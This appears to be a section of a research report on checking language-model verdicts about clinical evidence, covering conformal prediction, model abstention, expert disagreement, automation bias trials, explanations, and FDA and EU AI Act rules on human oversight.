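Agreement between the prompted models' runs is weak evidence that a verdict is right, since the models mostly repeat their mistakes. Comparing the prompted and fine-tuned versions of Phi-4 works better. The two disagree on 99 of the 500 statements, and the fine-tuned version is wrong on 43 of those. A reviewer who checked those 99 would catch roughly twice as many of its errors as one who checked a random 99, which would contain about 20. The reviewer would still miss the other 57 errors, which both versions made, though some of those may be mistakes in the experts' labels.

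Rewording the input is a tougher test than repeating it. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five models for triage decisions, such as whether a patient needs a clinic visit, and compared their answers with physicians' decisions. They took a majority vote over three runs, which removed most of the random variation. They then rewrote the patient descriptions, for instance in a more emotional tone or without the patient's gender.

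On cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same after rewriting, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points of accuracy on average, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. The physicians' near-zero change means little, because the team had selected cases where their majority was stable. The study tested triage rather than evidence checking, and its models are old by late 2026, but a hospital can still use the method by submitting each statement in two or three wordings and checking by hand any that get different verdicts. This won't catch every error, because a model can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. MedGemma-27B was the least affected by rewording but had the lowest accuracy on the original cases.

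### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of labels, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure. With 99 labelled cases and a target of at most 10% errors, it goes like this:

1. Collect 99 labelled pairs of statements and evidence that the model hasn't trained on. These are the calibration cases.
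2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A confident, correct verdict scores near 0 and a confident mistake scores near 1.
3. Sort the scores and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and α is the error target. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new item, calculate the score that each label would have if it were correct, and keep every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

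The guarantee holds because, if the new case resembles the calibration cases, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It is among the lowest 90 scores 90% of the time, and the set then includes the correct label.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.80. The system then keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.20:

| Item | Entailment | Contradiction | Not enough information | Labels kept |
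|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin D statement | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.06 | Contradiction |
| A closer call | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | Entailment, contradiction |
| An unclear case | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.40 | All three |

A hospital could accept the single-label results and send the rest to a person. But the 10% target applies to all the sets together, so the error rate among the accepted verdicts can be higher. If 60 of 100 items get a single label, the other 40 get two or three, and all ten misses fall among the 60, one in six accepted verdicts is wrong.

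*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore aims instead to guarantee a limit on the error rate among the answers the system gives. Some other methods limit the probability, across all questions, that the system answers and is wrong, which is a much weaker guarantee. If that limit is 5% and the system answers only a fifth of the questions, a quarter of its answers could be wrong.

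The guarantee also depends on the new cases resembling the calibration cases. A hospital would lose it if it calibrated on breast cancer trials and then checked statements about heart drugs, or if its vendor changed the model. The same would happen if it calibrated on NLI4CT, where half the statements are false, and then checked drafts in which nearly all are true. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a partial remedy, giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new question. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this kept the share of answer sets that contained the right answer closer to the target than the standard method did. This can't help much if no calibration case resembles the new one.

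Even when the cases do match, the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that a hospital might have drawn. With only 99 cases, the true figure for any one set typically differs from that average by about three points. A hospital could control false support in particular by calibrating separately for each label, but each label would then need about 99 cases.

When a model doesn't provide probabilities, developers can ask it the same question many times and use the share of answers with each label instead. But if the expected label never comes up, as happened with o3 on the drug-dose items in the knowledge-reasoning study, no threshold can put it in the set.

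*Knowing When to Abstain* reports that conformal prediction was generally robust at finding overconfident answers to medical questions, although some proprietary models need more study. It is probably the best-founded of these tools for checking statements, because the labels are few and fixed. But it sorts verdicts only as well as its underlying scores allow. If those scores are poor, most prediction sets contain two or three labels, and a person has to read nearly everything.

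### Holding back and committing too soon

A model can also signal doubt by answering "not enough information", though some models do so more readily than others. In a *DeepSciVerify* (2026) test on 565 scientific claims, each paired with an abstract, GPT-5.4 tended to give this verdict when the abstract was even slightly incomplete, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to give a definite verdict. The system's designers made use of GPT-5.4's caution by having another model judge more focused passages when the abstract doesn't settle the claim.

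Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models on 2,005 cancer-care decisions, 1,586 from the treatment guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a US group of cancer centres, and 419 from published cases of colorectal cancer. They counted a model as committing unsafely if it acted when the guideline called for more information, or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible.

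GPT-5.5 made unsafe commitments on 20.6% of the guideline items and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 20.9%. The other seven models did so on 4.2% to 7.7%. These two models weren't more accurate overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on the guideline items, 37.2%, compared with 30.2% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

The low rates of unsafe commitments don't prove that the cautious models could distinguish items that needed more information from those that didn't. About 84% of the guideline items needed more information, and a system that always asked for more would never make an unsafe commitment. When a specific fact was missing, the seven cautious models gave a fully correct answer only 11% to 24% of the time. In 3% to 9% of cases, a model's reasoning included the right next step but its final answer omitted it.

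On 42.1% of all items, none of the nine models was right. The figure was 35.7% for the guideline items alone, which is safer to use because a "correct" answer on the published cases meant matching what one doctor had done for an unusual patient. Two oncologists reviewed the reference answers for 80 of the unsolved items, and both called the answer wrong in only two. The scoring was strict, and all nine models got partial credit on more than half of the unsolved items, but the credit was usually close to zero. Trusting agreement among several frontier models would therefore miss many errors on this kind of task.

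Zhang and colleagues conclude that hospitals need systems that detect when a case is beyond a model's ability and pass the decision to a clinician, but they didn't build or test one. The benchmark's "handoff" items test whether a model can move a patient to another section of the guideline, and the best model got 14% of them right. No item tests whether a model recognises that a clinician should take over.

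A hospital also can't assume that a model's caution will stay the same on another task or after an update. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the quicker models to commit to an answer on scientific claims but among the more cautious on cancer decisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped to ask for more evidence 155 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so only 4 times.

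## How reliable are the people who check the verdicts?

People who check a model's doubtful verdicts may judge them wrongly. Experts often disagree about the same item even without AI, and several recent trials show that seeing a wrong AI answer makes their judgement worse.

### How often experts agree

Raw agreement is a flattering measure, because two people who guess will sometimes give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

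κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which two people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Two reviewers who each call half the statements true would agree on 50% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two people.

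Annotators of CIViC-Fact, a dataset of cancer variant claims, agreed 77.9% of the time (kappa 0.65). Reisle and colleagues found that 88.1% of the disagreements were between "not enough information" and one of the other two labels, so two annotators gave opposite verdicts in about 2.6% of comparisons. Most disagreements were over whether the paper had to state a detail of the claim or a reader could reasonably infer it. A hospital should expect the same kind of disagreement among its own reviewers unless it writes down how much inference it allows.

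On CliniFact, a dataset built from trial registrations, two groups of reviewers disagreed on 9% of the test items (kappa 0.85), and a senior reviewer settled those. The corrected labels matched the automatic labels of Zhang and colleagues only 80% of the time. Since the reviewers agreed with each other much more often than that, the automatic labelling rule was probably less reliable than they were.

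NLI4CT's agreement figures are harder to interpret. Three volunteers relabelled 100 test statements for Jullien and colleagues and matched the dataset's labels 85% of the time, but the paper reports a kappa of 0.83. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.70, so the 0.83 presumably measures how well the volunteers agreed with each other. If so, any two of them agreed on about 91 or 92 of the statements.

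If that reading is right, two volunteers typically both rejected the official label on about 11 statements in 100. If their mistakes were independent, they would both do so on only about two. Either the same statements misled both volunteers, or roughly one label in ten is open to dispute. Both are possible, because one expert wrote most of the statements and knew which answer each was meant to have.

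### What disagreement does to high scores

If a tenth of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a system that judges every item correctly will score only 90%, so small gains near the top are hard to interpret.

Disagreement also invites a bad comparison. The fine-tuned Llama scored 89% on CIViC-Fact, and the experts agreed 77.9% of the time, so it looks as if the model beat them by 11 points. But two fallible people agree less often than either of them is right. Suppose each expert gives the correct label with probability q, independently of the others, and divides any errors evenly between the two wrong labels. Two experts then agree with probability

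q² + (1 − q)² / 2

which equals 0.779 when q is about 0.88. On those assumptions a single expert would score about 88%, level with the model. Real experts share some misreadings, which would make the true figure lower, so this is only a rough estimate.

Small samples also make accuracy hard to judge. Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) conclude in *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* that GPT-4o checks facts with close to expert accuracy. In one test, it agreed with three pharmacists on all 20 clinical claims. But a checker with a true error rate of 14% would still get all 20 right about one time in 20.

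Their other test used GPT-4o's own advice to a woman who might be pregnant and was taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can harm a fetus. The pharmacists found 16 claims in it and rated 13 true and three mostly true. GPT-4o found 13 claims and rated them all true. It also missed a contradiction in the advice, which told her in one place to stop the drug after a positive test and in another to stop immediately. GPT-4o took 42 seconds, while the pharmacists took 18 minutes on average. But a checker that always answered "true" would have given the same verdicts as GPT-4o, so the test provides little evidence about its ability to catch errors.

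### When the model is right and the label is wrong

Models can also help find human mistakes. Reisle and colleagues ran their fine-tuned Llama three times on each of 1,431 entries in the CIViC database and flagged an entry if any run disagreed with the curated verdict. An expert reviewed the 278 flagged entries and could check 245 of them using the full text of the source article. Editors had already rejected, were already revising or needed to revise 91 of these 245.

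Of the 245 flags, 91 pointed to real problems and 154 were false alarms. Editors had rejected 25 of the 91 before the check. Of the remaining 66, 29 named something at the wrong level of detail, 17 needed a feature that CIViC added only in 2023, and 16 were human errors, such as naming colorectal cancer when the paper was about melanoma.

Similar audits have raised models' scores. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a method in which several language models relabel a dataset and experts re-annotate the items the models flag. Measured performance rose by up to 15%. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) covers MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical score calculations. Compared with 50 answers that physicians had worked out themselves, the original labels had an average relative error of 72.7%, and the new labels had one of 20.1%.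 The study concludes that the old labels had understated what current frontier models can do.

These audits may make the corrected scores too high if experts recheck only the items where models and labels disagree. The experts will then find the wrong labels that lowered the models' scores but miss those that match the models' errors. To guard against this, Reisle and colleagues also checked a random sample, and found errors in three of its 76 unflagged entries.

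### When the wrong answer is already on the screen

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite an error one should have caught. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

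In one trial, physicians with error-free AI advice averaged 84.9% on a diagnostic reasoning score, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points, averaged over all six cases. The advice was flawed on only three of them, so if the groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

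Estimates of how much wrong AI suggestions mislead clinicians vary widely. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support and changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38, or about 7%.

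The setting probably explains part of this range. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online crowdworkers who had no stake in the tasks. The four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work, as did three of the nine, which found much weaker effects.

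The most reassuring result comes from six systematic reviews that were already under way. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two ways of extracting data for these reviews. In one, Claude extracted the data and a reviewer verified it. In the other, people did all the work. Over 9,341 data elements, the error rate was 9.0% for the AI-assisted method and 11.0% for the human-only method, and the major error rates were 2.5% and 2.7%. The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The error rates are for the finished data, so they don't separate the quality of Claude's drafts from the reviewers' skill at catching its mistakes.

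### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that closely resembles checking a statement against evidence. They gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw the answer and cited passages from CORA, a system that retrieves passages from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

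Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Their judgements of the citations were much less reliable than that gain suggests. Three specialist physicians rated whether the passages supported CORA's answer to each of 192 questions. The published percentages imply that CORA got 24 of them wrong. On 11 of those 24, most of the physicians judged that at least one passage supported the wrong answer, so a majority vote missed nearly half of the errors.

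When a physician had been right and CORA wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good or bad citations at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

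Chanda and colleagues argue that a passage about the right disease and drug can look like proof even when it lacks the fact that settles the question. They say such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation.

### Doctors with AI against AI alone

In some trials, people with AI did worse than the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to work with or without a language model. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, not a significant difference, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

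Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the objection that the doctors had not known how to use the model. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to analyse each case independently, then compare its view with the clinician's and criticise both. In a trial with 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those using conventional resources scored 75%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. Better design therefore closed most of the gap between the clinicians and the AI, but the clinicians still did not measurably improve on the AI's score.

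In 219 decisions, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both. The physicians' final answers were right in 141 of these (64%). If they had always taken CORA's answer, they would have been right in 171 (78%), but wrong in the 48 where their own first answer was right.

The arithmetic is general. Suppose a model's verdicts are right with probability a. A reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong ones and wrongly overturns a share f of the right ones. The final accuracy is

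a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

When the model's accuracy, a, is 0.90, a reviewer who corrects half the errors adds five points, but overturning one correct verdict in 18 cancels that gain. As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct verdicts they could wrongly overturn. Review can still be useful, because average accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, while catching a false "supported" may be worth several needless objections. A reviewer can also object by asking for a second opinion, without overturning the verdict.

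### Do explanations help the reviewer or persuade them?

Reisle and colleagues had experts audit the explanations that four models wrote for their CIViC-Fact verdicts. The experts marked a major issue where the text contradicted the evidence, contradicted itself or drew an illogical inference. GPT-4.1 did best, with major issues in 14% of its explanations, while 84% were helpful with no issues or only minor ones. In one case it wrongly wrote that a study had tested ibuprofen. Gemini 2.5 spotted a misprinted variant name in a published paper by working out the amino acid from the genetic code.

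Only 39% to 45% of the Llama models' explanations were helpful. One of these models, a fine-tuned one, had the most accurate verdicts in the study, but its explanations were much less helpful to a reviewer than GPT-4.1's. Its training taught it to choose the right label, but few of the training examples included a written explanation.

Experts also found the explanations hard to judge. Their kappa was only 0.30 on the individual tags and 0.44 when all errors counted as one tag. The published rates come from a second round, in which another annotator or the group settled the differences. A reviewer with one minute per item can't be expected to do better.

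Studies reviewed in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found that explanations often make people more likely to agree with an answer, whether or not it is right. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't undo the harm. Two newer experiments seem to disagree.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to check answers that an AI had extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, one had the three most relevant paragraphs, and one had a language model's explanation of the answer. People with the paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article and took less time. People with the explanations were also fast but missed more of the errors. The model had been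 prompted to justify the answer, right or wrong, which is similar to a system justifying its own verdict.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 crowdworkers an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking sites, with or without explanations. All participants could open the source documents in the same window. They rated the documents the most useful information, but used them less when they also had an explanation. A later summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance, and that people often used the documents to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

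The results most likely differ because reviewers saw the explanation instead of the source text in one experiment and alongside it in the other. Reviewers can catch a bad explanation if they have the source text to check it against.

The form of the explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 radiologists to work alone or with GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone. The other two forms gave smaller gains that could have been due to chance.

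The team concludes that step-by-step explanations help physicians correct the model's errors, but its figures on wrong advice don't really support that. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, 25% to 31% of the time when it came alone, and 63% to 80% of the time when it came with a ranked list. The reasoning may have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct advice. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it gave step-by-step reasoning, and the benefit of that format was no longer significant when the team kept only the cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong.

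### What improves a check

The most common advice is to have reviewers commit to a verdict before they see the model's. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of a tool for systematic reviews, cites evidence that such forced thinking reduces over-reliance but that users like it less. *Justified or Just Convincing?* adds that such methods have cut over-reliance without making people better at telling good advice from bad. The physicians in the CORA study all answered first, and many still gave up correct answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI first, and scored 8.9 points lower on final diagnoses and next steps.

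Having the reviewer answer before seeing the model's verdict is still useful because it leaves a record of every disagreement. A hospital could send those items to a second reader instead of letting the first reviewer change the answer unnoticed. The model must not see the reviewer's verdict, though. Everett and colleagues compared a sample of cases in which the AI was supposed to list diagnoses independently. Its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the clinician went first, compared with 3% where the AI went first. The clinician's answers were in the prompt, and the AI had apparently anchored on them.

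The wording of the reviewer's task may matter too. In a small pilot, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true. In three sessions, participants read the documents and often ignored the AI. The team wanted to study the AI's influence, so it instead asked whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research. A hospital wants reviewers to read the evidence rather than rely on the AI, so "Does this section support the statement?" is probably a better question for them than "Do you accept this verdict?"

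Reviewers also need the source text in front of them. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people opened at least one of the linked sources only 22% to 28% of the time. A few retrieved paragraphs are enough for a simple fact, but Irons and colleagues suggest the full document for complex answers. To check a claim that something is missing from a trial, reviewers need at least the whole section.

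A warning from other models can direct attention to the right items. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, three with planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light, coloured by the average rating from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so the effect of each is unknown. Different models often make the same natural errors, so planted errors may be easier for other models to spot.

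Limiting how much each person checks may help, but this is less well tested. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure left the rate of automation bias at about 7% but made the resulting errors larger. None of the trials above varied the number of verdicts per reviewer. In the experiments with planted errors, about a quarter to a half of the AI's answers were wrong. A reviewer who has just approved 200 correct verdicts in a row has much less reason to look hard at the next one than reviewers in those experiments had. A hospital can test whether that reviewer is still checking carefully by including a few verdicts it knows are wrong.

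## What human oversight do laws and professional guidance require?

Most of the main rules on medical AI require only that a person can review a verdict, or that someone is responsible for overseeing the system. The main rules don't require a hospital to test whether its reviewers are still paying attention. Which rules apply depends on what the software is for, so the same model, given the same trial report and prompt, can be a research tool for one user and a medical device for another.

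Two examples from earlier sections show the difference. A team writing a systematic review asks whether a trial supports the claim that a nerve block relieves pain better than an injection around the joint. A clinician asks whether the evidence supports 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day for a woman whose eGFR is 25.

### The US conditions for unregulated software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from that category. FDA gives its current interpretation of the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. This guidance replaced a version from 6 January, which had replaced guidance from 2022. Critics thought the 2022 guidance added conditions with no basis in the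 statute, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA still listed the 29 January guidance as final in September. It isn't binding, but it shows how the agency intends to apply the law.

Software escapes device regulation only if it meets all four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as heart tracings.
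2. It works on medical information, such as a patient's record, peer-reviewed studies or practice guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The metformin verdict meets the first two criteria. FDA treats a single laboratory result, such as an eGFR of 25, as medical information, and a stream of readings from a glucose monitor as a pattern. Genetic data can fall into either category. Software that reads a file of a patient's gene variants is a device, but FDA's examples of unregulated software include a tool in which a clinician enters the result of an authorised mutation test and sees a list of matching approved drugs.

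The third condition is harder to apply because a verdict is a single answer, and FDA prefers software that offers options. The agency says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. Covington's later article, *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), points out that FDA doesn't define how a developer should decide whether only one option is appropriate. The metformin case looks easy, since FDA's examples of unregulated software include warnings that a drug is unsafe with a patient's condition. A verdict that a trial supports one cancer drug over another would be much harder to defend as the only appropriate answer.

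FDA also regards software that gives such recommendations to patients or their carers as a device. A tool that recommends treatment to patients based on their own descriptions of themselves therefore doesn't qualify for this exclusion, even if it shows all its evidence.

### A verdict with and without its source

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, identify the information it uses, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also show relevant patient facts and flag missing or unexpected data. Developers can use other methods if clinicians can still independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

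Two of FDA's examples are tools that search a database of clinical studies and rank drugs for a patient. The cancer tool passes because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, and shows which studies most closely match the patient. The depression tool fails, and is therefore a device, because it doesn't make the full reports available or identify the closest studies. FDA cites these defects together, so it is unclear whether missing reports alone would make a tool a device.

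The table applies the same reasoning to the metformin verdict. Its results are an interpretation of FDA's examples, because none of those examples is a tool that labels statements.

| What the clinician sees | Likely result under the fourth condition |
|---|---|
| "Contradiction" and nothing else | Fails, because there is nothing to review |
| "Contradiction, 92% confident" | Fails, because a number doesn't show the basis |
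| The verdict and a quoted sentence about kidney function | Unclear, because the clinician can't see what the quotation leaves out |
| The verdict, the quoted sentence, the full dated document, the patient's eGFR, a list of missing data, and test results for the tool | Probably passes, if the decision isn't urgent |

A developer who wants to meet this condition and follow FDA's advice about missing data has a good reason to include a "not enough information" label and to list what is missing, because a two-label system can't flag a missing test.

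Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition no matter how much evidence it shows, because FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review it. If the same woman arrived in an emergency department with signs of lactic acidosis, a tool meant to guide her immediate treatment would be a device. FDA also cites automation bias, since people rely more on software when they are in a hurry.

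Fine-tuned and prompted models meet these recommendations in different ways. The developer of a fine-tuned model can describe its labelled examples, so a cardiologist would know to be careful if they all came from breast cancer trials. The developer of a prompted tool usually can't describe the frontier model's training data but can still publish test results. FDA also thinks clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient. A prompted model can write out its reasoning, though not always reliably, while the developer of a fine-tuned encoder would have to show the evidence passage and the patient's data next to the label.

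The fourth condition concerns the software's design and intended use. It doesn't require the clinician to open the source document, and the software doesn't become a device if a clinician accepts every verdict without reviewing it. The maker of a tool that fails any of the conditions must follow the rules for devices, which can include getting FDA clearance before selling it.

### Which tools the EU's AI Act covers

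The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires human oversight, but only for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and that product must be assessed by an outside body before sale. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, which is one of those laws, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs outside assessment, so a verdict tool sold for use on individual patients would usually be high-risk.

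The rules are less clear for a checker built into a larger product. In July 2026, EU lawmakers clarified that AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health, but not if it is used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, count false positives and false negatives as possible failures. A vendor probably couldn't avoid the rules by calling a checker "quality control" if a wrong verdict could lead to a dangerous dose.

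### What the oversight duty asks for

The European Commission's *Article 14* page has the oversight duty itself. Makers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
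- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

For a tool that labels statements, correct interpretation is probably the most demanding of these. For example, the maker of a model trained on NLI4CT would need to tell reviewers that "contradiction" may mean just that the report doesn't mention something, or add a third label for those cases.

When certain systems identify a person from biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It has no equivalent rule for medicine. A reviewer of clinical verdicts must be able to override the system, but the article doesn't require them to read the evidence, reach their own verdict first or ask a second person.

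The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists hospitals' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital that controls the input data must make sure they are relevant to the system's purpose. For a tool that checks statements, those data would probably include any evidence the hospital's own software retrieves. The article sets no limit on how many verdicts one person may review and leaves hospitals free to organise the work.

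A hospital that prompts or fine-tunes a general model into a high-risk system can also take on the maker's duties, because it can become the system's "provider", the AI Act's term for the party responsible for its design. The original company must then cooperate, for example by sharing known limitations, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital should check a frontier model's terms for this restriction before building on it.

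### When the EU duties start

Neither oversight duty applies yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Organisations that make or use AI become responsible for their staff's AI literacy |
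| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product law can replace parts of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for a separate list of sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for medical devices and other regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A verdict tool that goes on sale before August 2028 can stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The regulation doesn't specify how this applies to a tool built on a hosted model that its provider updates without notice. Replacing the underlying model looks like a significant change, but a small update may not be one. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, have to comply by 2030 even if their design doesn't change significantly.

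The duties for medical devices could also shrink before they take effect. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports a December 2025 proposal to move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where few of its requirements apply directly. The July regulation moved only machinery there, and the law firm Taylor Wessing concludes in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* that AI medical devices remain in the high-risk category. But the regulation tells the Commission to specify where device law already provides equal protection, and the Commission may then limit Article 14. Article 26 isn't among the articles it may limit, so the hospital's duty to assign competent overseers would remain.

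The AI literacy duty is the AI Act's only staff-training requirement in force for these tools in December 2026. Since July, organisations have had to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the law now states that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The duty applies to both review teams and hospitals because it covers professional use of any AI system.

### Systematic reviews and wider guidance

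Professional bodies, rather than device regulators, set most of the expectations for evidence reviews. In 2025, Cochrane (which publishes reviews of medical treatments), the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence agreed a joint position, published as *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). Under this position, reviewers should use AI with human oversight and fully report any AI that makes or suggests judgements. Developers should publish enough information for reviewers to decide whether a tool is suitable.

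Deciding whether a trial supports a statement is a judgement, so a review team that used a model to check the nerve-block claim would have to report using the model. A useful report would include the model, version and prompt, since all three affect the verdicts.

The oversight principle doesn't specify how many people should check the verdicts or whether they should check all of them. Gartlehner, who signed the statement, led the study in which a single reviewer verified the data Claude extracted, and this produced slightly fewer errors than the human-only method. Using two independent reviewers or checking a random sample could arguably also satisfy the principle. Flemyng and colleagues also announce a joint AI methods group and support RAISE, which gives separate recommendations to reviewers, tool developers and organisations.

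The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates treatments for the health service. Its 2024 position statement covers the use of AI in evidence submitted by companies and others. NICE expects them to declare their use of AI, and wants AI to add to human work without replacing it, with a capable and informed person involved. That describes the person but doesn't set out a checking procedure. According to a King's College London library guide, the statement also aims to help NICE's committees and outside assessment groups critique AI methods, so people outside the company may question a model's verdicts.

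In its 2024 guidance on general-purpose generative models, the World Health Organization warns of automation bias and of clinicians handing difficult choices to the model. It recommends that governments require independent audits after large-scale release. Those audits would examine the system as a whole, so they can supplement but not replace the review of individual verdicts. WHO's recommendations are not legally binding.

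### The two uses compared

| Rule | Nerve-block verdict in a review | Metformin verdict for one patient | What the reviewing person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, in effect now | Probably outside it | Applies; the tool is a device unless it meets all four conditions | Nothing specific; the software must make review possible |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, from August 2028 | Normally outside them | Apply if the tool is a device that needs outside assessment | Be competent and trained, and able to override; no set procedure |
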